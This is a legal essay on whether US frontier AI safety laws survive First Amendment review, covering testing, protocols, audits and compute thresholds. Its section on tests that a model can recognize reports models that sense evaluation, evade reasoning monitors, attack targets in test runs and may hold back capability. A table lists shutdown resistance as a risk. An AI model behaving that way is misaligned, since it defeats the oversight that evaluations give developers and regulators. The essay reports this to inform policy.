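The enacted safety laws mostly do not cover persuasion. California's definition of catastrophic risk does cover extortion and theft by false pretense, if a model commits them without meaningful human oversight and causes enough damage. Those crimes are committed with words, but the First Amendment does not protect extortion or fraud, and Sunstein argues that speech unprotected when it comes from a person is also unprotected when it comes from AI.

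| Risk | How the harm occurs | Would it occur if nobody understood the output? | Likely treatment of a duty aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries out a cyberattack | Computers execute its commands | Yes, unless the attack depends on deceiving someone | Content-neutral |
| The model resists shutdown | Its developer loses control of it | Usually yes | Content-neutral |
| The model gives a user instructions for a biological weapon | A person learns from the text and acts on it | No | Disputed; a duty to test is safer than a duty to block |
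| The model manipulates or persuades | A person's beliefs or choices change | No | Content-based, with exceptions such as fraud |

### One law that requires two tests

A hypothetical statute would require a developer to run two tests before releasing a frontier model. The weapons clause would test whether the model can give a user instructions that would substantially help in making a biological weapon. The hacking clause would test whether the model can break into computer networks without human direction. If the model can do either, the developer must install effective safeguards before releasing it. This statute is closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to any enacted state law.

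To test for hacking, the developer could put the model on an isolated network of practice computers, hide a file on one of them and use software to check whether the model retrieves it. To test whether the model can help with biological weapons, the developer might ask it how to obtain, grow and spread a pathogen, and have biologists grade whether the answers are accurate and complete enough to help someone with little training.

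A challenger would say that the weapons clause is content-based on its face because it singles out one subject: an answer about growing a dangerous virus counts against the model, while one about growing tomatoes does not. Under *Reed*, the state's good intentions would not matter. Calling the answers "capabilities" would not help the state much, because the model demonstrates the capability by giving someone information. The challenger would add that the required safeguards are largely refusals, so a law that appears to regulate testing would have the state decide which answers the model may not give.

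The challenger could also describe the effect on readers. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that held booksellers responsible for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court feared that booksellers would protect themselves by stocking fewer books, and that the public would lose access to lawful ones as a result. A developer facing large penalties might similarly make its model refuse ordinary questions about virology.

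The state would answer that the statute covers a model because of how it was trained, regardless of what the model talks about. The weapons clause specifies what the developer must measure. It does not stop anyone from publishing a history of the Soviet biological weapons program, arguing that the United States should restart its own, or asking a model about either. Running the test requires the developer to elicit the dangerous answers, which suggests that the duty is not aimed at suppressing them. And if *Austin* allows an official to read a billboard to classify it, a state can surely ask a company to read its own model's answers.

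Each side has a good point about a different part of the clause. The duty to test and keep records restricts none of a model's output to the public, and a court would probably review it under O'Brien if it found any burden on speech. The duty to install safeguards before release is much harder to defend as content-neutral, because it treats two answers differently based on what a reader would learn from them. The hacking clause avoids this problem in most applications, because the state can describe the harm and the developer can measure it without referring to anything a person reads.

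The enacted state laws contain a smaller version of this difficulty, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude publicly available information. A state can cite the exclusion as proof that it cares only about what a model adds to a person's abilities. A challenger can reply that applying the exclusion means comparing the information in an answer with the information already in books and on websites, which is plainly an inquiry into content. But those laws mostly leave the developer to decide which answers to block.

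A court that found the weapons clause content-based would not have to strike down the hacking clause too. State law determines whether a court can sever one part of a state statute from the rest. California courts ask whether the invalid part is grammatically separable, whether the rest works without it, and whether the legislature would have wanted the rest on its own. The hacking clause should meet all three conditions. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court similarly removed a content-based exception for collecting government debt from the federal ban on robocalls and left the ban in place.

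A judge could also sever the safeguards requirement from the weapons clause and keep the testing requirement. The state could then no longer require developers to block the answers, but developers would still have to test whether their models give them.

Severing would be harder if the legislature had used a single phrase, such as "dangerous capabilities," for both risks. The judge could not remove words that covered only one risk, and would instead have to forbid enforcement against weapons instructions and allow it against hacking. The state could not rely on *TikTok*, because the Court left open how to review a law with mixed justifications. A careful legislature would list each risk in its own clause and include a severability provision, as New York did.

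### The state's replies on weapons instructions

After *Austin*, it is not enough for a challenger to the weapons clause to argue that somebody has to read the model's answers to grade them. The reader here is also a biologist working for the developer, so there is less danger than usual that an official will punish answers out of dislike. A stronger argument is that the biologist grades the substance of the answer, whereas Austin's inspectors read a billboard to find out where something was.

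The state can reply that it regulates the text for what it does, regardless of what it expresses. Salib and colleagues compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which would be constitutional even though it would temporarily prevent protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works well for a rule about hacking but less well for written instructions, which, unlike a fire, do harm only if someone understands them. Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* draws a similar line. A state might restrict source code for its function, because a computer can run it without anyone reading it, but descriptions of the same algorithm in ordinary language are dangerous "precisely because they communicate to humans" what to do.

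A state could partly answer the reading objection by changing the test. A developer could give novices harmless laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. The result would measure what the model enables people to do, and biologists would no longer need to read and grade its answers. That would make the clause look more like ordinary product testing. It would not satisfy Ely, because the novices would still succeed by reading what the model wrote.

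The state can also point out that the clause favors no viewpoint. A model may praise or condemn biological weapons, and the biologist marks only whether the procedure would work. This is not a complete defense under *Reed*, where Thomas wrote that a law banning sound trucks only for political speech would be content-based even if it treated every party alike. Viewpoint neutrality still helps the state avoid the problem Colorado had in *Chiles*, and it would matter to any judge who shares Breyer's view that courts should ask whether officials are realistically trying to suppress ideas.

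The remaining reply is that the First Amendment does not protect working instructions for a mass-casualty weapon. Having to read the instructions does not defeat this reply, because courts also have to read speech to decide whether it is a threat or a fraud. Salib and colleagues think that the outputs SB 1047 targeted would almost certainly fall into an unprotected or less protected category, such as speech integral to criminal conduct. That category comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949). Volokh objects that courts and governments have since used it to defend restrictions on speech ranging from doctors' advice about medical marijuana to public profanity.

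The precedents also tend to depend on what the speaker intended or knew. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for purposes of the case that it meant to assist criminals. A federal statute on bomb-making information applies only if the person distributing it intends a crime or knows that the recipient does. A developer that releases a general-purpose model does not intend to assist crime and does not know who will misuse the model.

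Volokh proposes an exception that fits frontier safety laws better. He would protect most speech that happens to help criminals, but not speech that could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if that speech also has lawful uses. The obstacle is *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by weighing the costs of speech against its benefits. A state would have to persuade the Court that weapons instructions belong to a category that has historically been unprotected, which is possible but uncertain.

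If none of these replies worked, the weapons clause would face strict scrutiny, and it might survive. Few interests are more compelling than preventing a plague, and Thomas wrote in *Reed* that a narrow ordinance about signs warning of hazards might well pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on material support for terrorist groups, even though it applied a more demanding standard than O'Brien because the ban covered training and advice. But the state would have to defend the exact wording of the clause much more carefully than under O'Brien.

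### Hostile motives and loose definitions

A law with neutral text is still content-based if the legislature adopted it because it disagreed with a message. The Court repeated this rule in *Austin*, even though Warren had refused to examine motive in *O'Brien*. In *Sorrell*, the Vermont legislature had complained in its findings about the influence of drug companies' marketing, and the Court treated those findings as evidence that a limit on using prescription records was aimed at the marketers' speech.

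A developer challenging a safety law would look for similar evidence, such as a formal finding that chatbots spread the wrong politics, or an attorney general who investigates only companies whose models criticize the governor. SB 53's findings concern transparency and safety, so they provide little such evidence. A bill that combined weapons testing with a rule against "ideological bias" would provide much more, and might lead a court to doubt the testing duty too.

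Scholars disagree about how much motive should matter. The Volokh Conspiracy post *Free Speech, Content-Based Laws, and Legislative Motives* disagrees with Elena Kagan, who wrote on the subject before joining the Court, and the law professor Jed Rubenfeld. Both argued that the First Amendment is chiefly aimed at government action motivated by a desire to suppress speech. The post replies that even when legislators sincerely want to prevent a harm and care little whether speech or conduct causes it, their law can restrict speech as much as an openly content-based one. A legislature that restricts weapons instructions because it fears a pandemic has a plainly innocent motive, which would help the state considerably under Kagan's approach but hardly at all under Volokh's.

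A vague definition of harm creates a different danger, because officials can interpret it to fit their own opinions after the law passes. Thomas's example in *Reed* was Virginia's ban on "improper solicitation" by lawyers. The ban was supposedly meant to maintain professional standards, but Virginia tried to use it against the NAACP's civil rights litigation. The Court rejected the attempt in *NAACP v. Button* (1963). A duty to prevent "harmful" or "unsafe" outputs would invite similar abuse. Sunstein argues that even a law that simply barred AI from producing any unprotected speech might be too vague to enforce, since lawyers themselves argue about what is unprotected.

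The enacted state laws probably satisfy this requirement because their high casualty and damage thresholds and short list of causes leave officials little room to target a model for the opinions in its output. If a legislature added "serious harm to public debate" to the list, officials would have to decide which messages damage debate, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to that addition even if its sponsors sincerely feared AI.

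## Narrow tailoring of testing and protocol duties

A safety duty that a court accepts as content-neutral must still be narrowly tailored to the danger it addresses. Under *Ward*, a law meets this requirement if the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government has the burden of proof (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

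The first half of the rule is fairly easy to meet because the law only has to work better than no law at all. The second half concerns what else the law restricts. The Supreme Court wrote in *Ward* that the "essence of narrow tailoring" is to address the source of a problem without significantly restricting speech that does not cause it. Even a complete ban can pass, but only if everything it forbids is part of the problem. That condition is hard to meet for frontier models because nearly everything people do with them is harmless. Keeping a model off the market to stop a few people from using it to poison others would also deny it to everyone who wants it for ordinary tasks, such as writing a cover letter. Those users would lose nothing under a rule that requires the developer to test the model and record the results.

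### How closely courts look at alternatives

A government that ignores milder measures can lose even under this fairly lenient rule, as Massachusetts did at the Supreme Court in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The state had banned most people from standing within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway. Eleanor McCullen and others used to wait there and try to talk patients out of abortions in quiet, personal conversations. One of them estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before the ban and none afterward. The Court agreed that the law was content-neutral and served public safety, but still struck it down.

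Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Massachusetts could instead have enforced its existing law against blocking clinic entrances, copied New York City's ban on following and harassing people near a clinic, or asked judges for injunctions against particular offenders. Massachusetts replied that it had tried such measures, but it could not name a single prosecution in at least 17 years, and its latest injunctions dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. A police captain had testified that fixed zones would make officers' work much easier. Roberts accepted this but wrote that the state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

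The U.S. Supreme Court applied narrow tailoring far more leniently in *Paxton*, the 2025 case about age checks on sexually explicit websites. The challengers suggested that Texas encourage parents to install filtering software, or make internet providers block adult sites unless a household opted in. Justice Thomas replied that the law would stand even if those measures worked as well or better, because Texas would protect children less effectively without the age checks and the law placed no substantial burden on adults that didn't serve that goal. He also noted that gambling sites, car rental companies and some pornographic sites already used the methods Texas required.

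Thomas described intermediate scrutiny as "deferential but not toothless." He said, for example, that a rule requiring an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age would fail it, and Texas conceded that it could not require one.

The two opinions are hard to reconcile word for word, but the size of the burden explains much of the difference. Massachusetts had closed part of the public sidewalk, where speech gets special protection, to people who had obstructed nobody. Texas let adults see everything they could see before, once they proved their age. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court (2025) distinguished *McCullen* on the separate ground that Congress had not ignored less restrictive approaches already known to work. A court reviewing a safety duty will therefore probably look harder at alternatives if the duty keeps a model from the public, or if another state's milder law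 has worked well.

Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, reads *Paxton* broadly and argues that content-neutral age checks for chatbots would probably survive. Frontier safety duties are a harder case because Texas was keeping children from material they had no right to see, whereas a duty that delays a model withholds it from adults who want it for ordinary research and writing.

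*McCullen* contains a useful argument for the states. Roberts contrasted the clinic zones with the 100-foot zones around polling places that the Court had upheld in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992). Voter intimidation is hard to detect, and the police usually have to stay away from the polls, so laws against intimidation catch only the most blatant cases. Obstruction outside a clinic, by contrast, happens in plain view. A dangerous capability in an unreleased model is more like voter intimidation, because outsiders cannot see that a model can break into networks until somebody tests it or a break-in occurs.

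### Testing a model before release

Testing takes money, skilled staff and time. These demands don't restrict speech by themselves, though a long enough delay could. The burden becomes serious when the law also dictates what the developer must do after a bad result. The benefit of testing is that the developer learns about a danger while it can still add safeguards or change its plans, which is most valuable before an open-weight release.

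The main alternative is to punish harm after it happens. A developer could argue that hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, just as blocking a clinic's entrance was already a crime in Massachusetts. The state can answer that police can move someone blocking a doorway, but a prosecution cannot undo a mass poisoning. Victims also cannot collect their full damages if the amount exceeds everything the developer owns. Criminal law also relies on deterring people, and in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents no person had decided to break in.

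Salib and colleagues argued in June 2024 that SB 1047 was tailored closely enough to its aim. Under the version they reviewed, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had certain hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it had to take precautions against people using those capabilities. The bill therefore restricted release only when the developer could not make that certification, and only to prevent mass-casualty events and similarly grave harms.

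They also described rules that would fail. California might reject every certificate without reading it, or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet. Neither rule would have much to do with safety.

But they do not think a rule is unconstitutional merely because a model fails it. They imagine a regulation that requires red-teaming, in which experts try to trick a model into doing something dangerous, such as designing a new biological weapon. If the model complies and the developer cannot find a safeguard that works, the developer cannot release the model until safety research improves. They compare this delay to a burn ban in a dry year.

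A burn ban fits its purpose well partly because it ends when it rains, but a model's release might be delayed much longer. Salib and colleagues acknowledged that no reliable method existed to stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, so a standard that required one could have blocked every sufficiently capable model. They distinguish such a standard from an unconstitutional one by the state's intent, but the second half of the *Ward* test concerns a law's effects. A developer could argue that an unattainable standard burdens as much harmless speech when the state adopts it in good faith as when it adopts it in bad faith.

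The state would cite *TikTok*. The Supreme Court upheld the ban partly because a sale would lift it, although the government did not dispute that ByteDance could not feasibly sell in the time allowed. So a condition that is very hard to meet does not automatically invalidate a law. A state regulating domestic companies should not rely on this too heavily, because that decision depended so much on the involvement of a foreign adversary.

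Critics of SB 1047 thought its final standard, "reasonable care," was too vague. Rinehart quotes a blog commenter who applied a traditional negligence formula, under which a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. For a 10 percent chance of a $100 trillion loss, the formula would require any precaution costing up to $10 trillion. Rinehart calls this absurd, and a court would be unlikely to apply the formula that way. But the standard is still hard to use here, because if experts disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand, they will also disagree about which precautions are reasonable.

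The law professor Jess Miers made a more practical objection in Techdirt's *SB 1047*. Miers argued that red-teaming works best in private and with little friction, and that a developer that expects each flaw to bring liability and delay may avoid looking for flaws. This objection is relevant to the first half of *Ward*, because a testing law that led to less honest testing would make the public less safe. Miers also complained about the cost of reassessing a model after every modification, which would most burden small companies that adapt other developers' models.

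Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* criticized an earlier draft of the bill for making developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model was safe before they had tested it. The trade group had a point, since a certificate not based on testing gives the state very little information and so adds a burden without adding much safety. The group also quoted a critic who warned that developers of open-weight models would be liable indefinitely for whatever other people later trained those models to do.

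A testing law is most likely to burden too much speech when it restricts open-weight release. Salib and colleagues accept that a developer probably could not meet the bill's precautions for a model whose weights were openly available. The state can argue that no partial restriction would work, because users can retrain a downloaded model and remove its safeguards. A court would probably accept this argument for a model that had given testers substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon. It should be much less willing to accept a ban on publishing any frontier model's weights, whatever the tests found. Such a ban would resemble the ban on leaflets that Kennedy said would fail.

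### Tests that a model can recognize

FIRE, a free-speech organization, reads *Paxton* as requiring, as *Turner* did, that a law directly and materially advance the government's interest. A developer could argue that a testing duty fails this requirement if the model recognizes the tests and behaves well only during them, since the results would not show how it behaves otherwise.

Some evidence supports that worry. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. AISI's October follow-up on the hacking exercise found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone does not show whether these models are safer or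 only behave better when they suspect a test.

However, in the same follow-up, AISI replayed the scenario and told the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. This suggests the model had not attacked merely because it thought the target was fictional, so the exercise may have been a fair guide to how it would behave outside a test.

Whether a model recognizes a test also matters less when the test measures what the model can do. If a model retrieves a hidden file from a practice network, it can break into such networks, whether or not it knew the network was fake. Failure to retrieve the file is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may be holding back.

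A test can also miss a danger by chance. Only 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's exercise went wrong. If each run carried that risk independently, a developer would have about a 43 percent chance of seeing nothing go wrong in 10 runs and about a 1 percent chance in 50. A law that requires "a test" without specifying the number of runs could accomplish very little.

These weaknesses probably do not defeat a testing duty under the first half of the *Ward* test. New York did not have to prove that its sound technician would keep every concert quiet, and a test that catches some dangerous models is better than none. Anthropic also designed new tests after its audits fell short, which is some evidence that developers still find testing worthwhile.

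Unreliable tests cause more trouble under the second half of the narrow tailoring standard. If a law blocks every model that fails a test, and the test wrongly fails many harmless models, a substantial part of the law's burden on speech does nothing for safety, which *Ward* forbids. So a state can reasonably require rough tests if the developer only has to record and consider the results, but it needs better tests before a bad result can block a release.

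### Adopting a protocol and following it

A duty to write a safety protocol has little effect on expression if the document stays inside the company, but a duty to publish it raises a separate question about compelled speech. Writing the protocol is useful because the developer has to decide, before it has a finished model and a launch date, which results would be alarming and who could stop a release.

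The alternative is to rely on voluntary commitments. Rinehart preferred the 2024 agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. A state can answer that such agreements cover only the companies that sign them. The law firm Akerman observes that the largest developers presumably have comprehensive safety policies already. Those policies help a state show that the burden is modest, just as Texas benefited from the fact that websites already checked ages. They also let a developer ask what the law adds. The state's best answer is that the law makes the promises enforceable and covers new companies, which may have no such policy.

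That enforceability comes from the separate duty to follow the protocol. The burden of that duty depends on what the developer has promised. Running a promised test costs money, while a promise to withhold a model that fails may keep the model from the public. But the developer chose that condition, and SB 53, for example, does not forbid it from revising its protocol. A court would have trouble finding that a developer's own recent promise restricts far more speech than safety requires.

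A milder law might require only disclosure and leave customers and journalists to react. They could read a published protocol but not see whether the company had run the tests in it. Disclosure may not even be the lighter burden, because an order to publish compels speech. In March 2026 the federal trial judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. The case is on appeal, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the transparency duties in all three state safety laws. A duty to follow a protocol does not compel speech, so it could survive a ruling that struck down the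 duty to publish one.

The vagueness objection also applies to protocols. Akerman lists several terms that SB 315 leaves undefined, including "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight," but expects a vagueness challenge to have difficulty succeeding. Vague terms can make a law less narrowly tailored because a nervous company will restrict more than the law requires. Letting developers define their own thresholds reduces this problem, but a careless developer can then promise very little.

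### Submitting to an outside audit

An audit costs money and exposes confidential documents to outsiders, but it does not stop the developer from speaking or releasing a model. It checks whether the company did what it promised. Without audits, the state would depend on whistleblowers, or on investigations by an attorney general's office that may have no specialists in frontier AI.

Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit mainly because they thought nobody was ready to perform it. According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association complained that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators, and urged Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. TechNet, another industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations." The bill's House sponsor, Rep. Daniel Didech, replied that an auditing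 industry was developing and included large accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

TechNet's objection is reasonable as policy but not very strong as a tailoring argument. Under SB 315, the auditor mostly checks compliance, and an accounting firm can confirm that a promised test took place without knowing whether it was a good test. The 2028 start date also gives auditors time to agree on methods. The objection would have more force against the FRONTIER Act, whose licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

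A challenger could also point out that no other state required audits when Illinois passed its law. In *McCullen*, the Supreme Court was concerned that no other state had fixed buffer zones, since this suggested that Massachusetts had overlooked milder measures. But the Court was concerned because the zones seriously restricted speech. Audits barely restrict it, so Illinois has much less need to justify being the only state to require them.

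### Drafting features that affect the fit

A legislature can improve its position under *McCullen* by holding hearings on why milder measures are inadequate before it drafts any operative text. A state that wanted to order specific tests, for instance, should examine what SB 53 has achieved since January 2026, which dangers it does not address, and what existing criminal law and voluntary agreements have accomplished. A finding that direct orders would be easier to enforce would not be enough.

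The consequences of a failed test matter more than the test itself. A law is more narrowly tailored if the developer must first investigate, add safeguards or limit the model to vetted users, and must withhold the model only if those steps are inadequate. The restriction should end when the developer shows that a new safeguard works. An automatic and indefinite ban after one bad result would be much harder to defend, especially if harmless models often fail the test. If an official decides when the ban ends, the law may also raise a licensing problem.

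The statute should identify the danger that a test must measure and let developers use any method that measures it at least as well. It could require enough runs to detect rare behavior and an attempt to check whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Fixed technical instructions would soon be out of date, but developers would not know what an undefined duty to make models "safe" required. A legislature could also address Miers's objection by penalizing companies that skip tests or hide results, while protecting those that find a flaw and report it promptly.

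Some requirements would weaken almost any safety law. A developer cannot truthfully certify that nobody will ever misuse its model, and a full round of testing after every trivial update would add cost but little information. A more sensible law would require retesting only when a change could plausibly affect a dangerous capability or remove a safeguard.

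## Coverage by training compute and revenue

A well-designed testing duty can still be poorly tailored if it applies to the wrong developers. Legislators cannot know in advance which models will be dangerous, so they use training compute and the developer's revenue as proxies. Whether a safety law is narrowly tailored therefore depends partly on how well those proxies separate models that could contribute to a catastrophe from models that could not.

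### The thresholds

The final text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. In June 2024, California legislative staff relied on the cost figure to answer complaints that the bill would burden startups. They also described the targeted models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist."

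The enacted laws dropped the cost threshold and added a revenue threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a protocol, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

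New York began with a different rule. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the version signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent a total of over $100 million on computing power. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses both of California's figures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315.

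The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the pending federal bill on shutdown capability, sets its compute threshold in dollars rather than operations. It covers a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers it through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

| Law or bill | Training threshold | Revenue threshold | Fine-tuning and later training |
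|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | None | Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Counts toward the total |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Counts toward the total |
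| SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Counts toward the total |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing power | At least $500 million from the covered technology | The bill does not say |

The three state laws count the operations a developer uses in the original training run plus those it uses for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on additional data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material modifications. Without that rule, a developer could split its training into two stages and count only the first.

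The state laws probably do not cover a company that makes small changes to another company's frontier model. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. SB 315 is slightly less explicit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's law excludes companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them. These limits protect small businesses but also leave out a company that downloads a frontier model's weights and cheaply removes the safeguards.

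### Counting the operations

The statutes set a compute threshold but do not specify how to count operations toward it. Engineers commonly estimate the operations in a training run as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). Active parameters are the model weights used to process a given token, which in many models are only some of the total. For each token, the computer performs two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

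The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 shows that the estimate works reasonably well. It has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives about 3 × 10^24.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

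The model falls 4 percent short of the threshold, so the state laws do not cover it. If the developer used 42 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26 operations and the laws would cover the model. The original model could also exceed the threshold later if the developer used a little more than 4 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning.

Courts do not make a legislature justify the exact number it chooses for a limit, although any numerical limit puts some nearly identical cases on opposite sides. Here, the last two trillion tokens can put a model over the threshold without turning it from harmless to dangerous. In *Burson*, the polling-place case, Tennessee's highest court had suggested a 25-foot zone instead of a 100-foot one. The U.S. Supreme Court's lead opinion, though applying strict scrutiny, treated the choice as a matter of degree that the Constitution did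 not settle. A developer just over the threshold would also have trouble challenging the rule based on its own case, because under *Ward*, courts judge a rule against the whole problem it addresses.

The narrow margin matters more for enforcement. The formula is rough and omits some computation, including what a model uses to generate text during reinforcement learning. Its error could easily exceed the gap between the two models in the example. The developer has its own records, but outsiders often have to estimate the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold.

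A developer could also avoid the law by stopping training just below the compute threshold. A company trying to lead the field would give up a lot by doing this, because the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A company slightly behind the leaders would give up much less.

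### How well compute tracks dangerous capability

Training compute can serve as a threshold because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on standard tests. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act also uses compute as a proxy for capability, with a threshold one-tenth as high.

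The correlation is much weaker among individual models near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for the older GPT-4.5 because it had shifted its effort to training after the initial run. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, and thought the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The state laws count compute used for the original run and later modifications of the model, but apparently not for the experiments the developer ran to learn how to train it.

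Grok 4 is another awkward case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 10% and 40% as much compute as training Grok 4.

Better training methods cause a larger problem for a fixed threshold, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this reduction, including one from Epoch AI, of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year. It looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and its highest figure depends partly on a subjective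 weighting of those levels.

On the lower of these estimates, SB 53's compute threshold becomes outdated within a few years, while on the higher one it was outdated within months of the law taking effect. If a capability required 10^26 operations at the start of 2025, a developer could match it two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations if the requirement falls threefold each year, or about 2.8 × 10^22 if it falls sixtyfold.

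Distillation lets a developer save compute by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A&O Shearman reports that New York's act, as first signed, applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment removed that clause. A distilled model is a new model, so the state laws probably count only the operations used to train it, not those used to train the larger one.

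The thresholds also exclude computation at the time of use. A developer can make a finished model more effective by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, without adding to the training total. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of the underlying chips had grown 2.6 times. So a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may be able to do considerably more in 2027 than it could have when California chose that threshold.

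Training compute can therefore help roughly identify which models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor indicator of which of them are dangerous.

### Harmless models above the line

The 10^26 threshold covered very few models when California adopted it. Epoch AI believed Grok-3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. That May, it projected that about 30 notable models (plausibly 10 to 80) would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, and about 235 by 2030. Those projections count each major training run once. The laws also require a transparency report for each substantially modified version, so the number of reports could be much higher.

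Many of those models will probably turn out to be harmless, which could be a problem for the state under the second half of the *Ward* test. The seriousness of the problem depends on what the law does to those models. The enacted duties cost the developer of a harmless model some money but do not keep the model from anyone. A court would therefore probably accept a crude threshold for these duties, just as it would accept a rule requiring fire inspections for all large buildings.

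Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 training operations by 2030. A state that banned the release of every model above that threshold would suppress all of them to stop the few that could help cause a catastrophe. SB 1047 avoided this mistake because exceeding its compute threshold did not by itself bar a release.

It is harder to say whether a fixed threshold becomes more overinclusive with time. Epoch AI thinks regulators will find a threshold of 10^26 operations difficult to work with after a few years because so many models will meet it. A developer could add that a model far behind the frontier poses little danger once hospitals and banks have learned to defend themselves against it. However, with better training methods, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2029 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. Defenses against hacking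 may keep up with that improvement, but it would be optimistic to assume the same of defenses against biological weapons.

### Dangerous models below the line

The thresholds' more serious weakness is that they exclude some potentially dangerous models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was trained with only about a thirtieth of the compute that would bring it under the state laws, and it fell below even the European threshold. Open-weight models have also been catching up quickly in hacking ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If developers can train such models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the state laws do not cover some of the systems that worry legislators most. A model trained only on biological data would probably not be covered either, because the laws apply only to general-purpose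 models.

A challenger would use these gaps to argue that the line has nothing to do with safety. The best precedent for that argument is *Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993). The city had ordered two companies to remove 62 newsracks that held commercial publications, while leaving 1,500 to 2,000 newspaper racks on its sidewalks. Cincinnati wanted safer and more attractive streets, but the commercial racks were no more of an obstacle than the newspaper racks. The Supreme Court held that the city had not shown a reasonable fit between the removal order and its goals. The Court applied a separate test for commercial speech, but that test requires much the same kind of fit as O'Brien.

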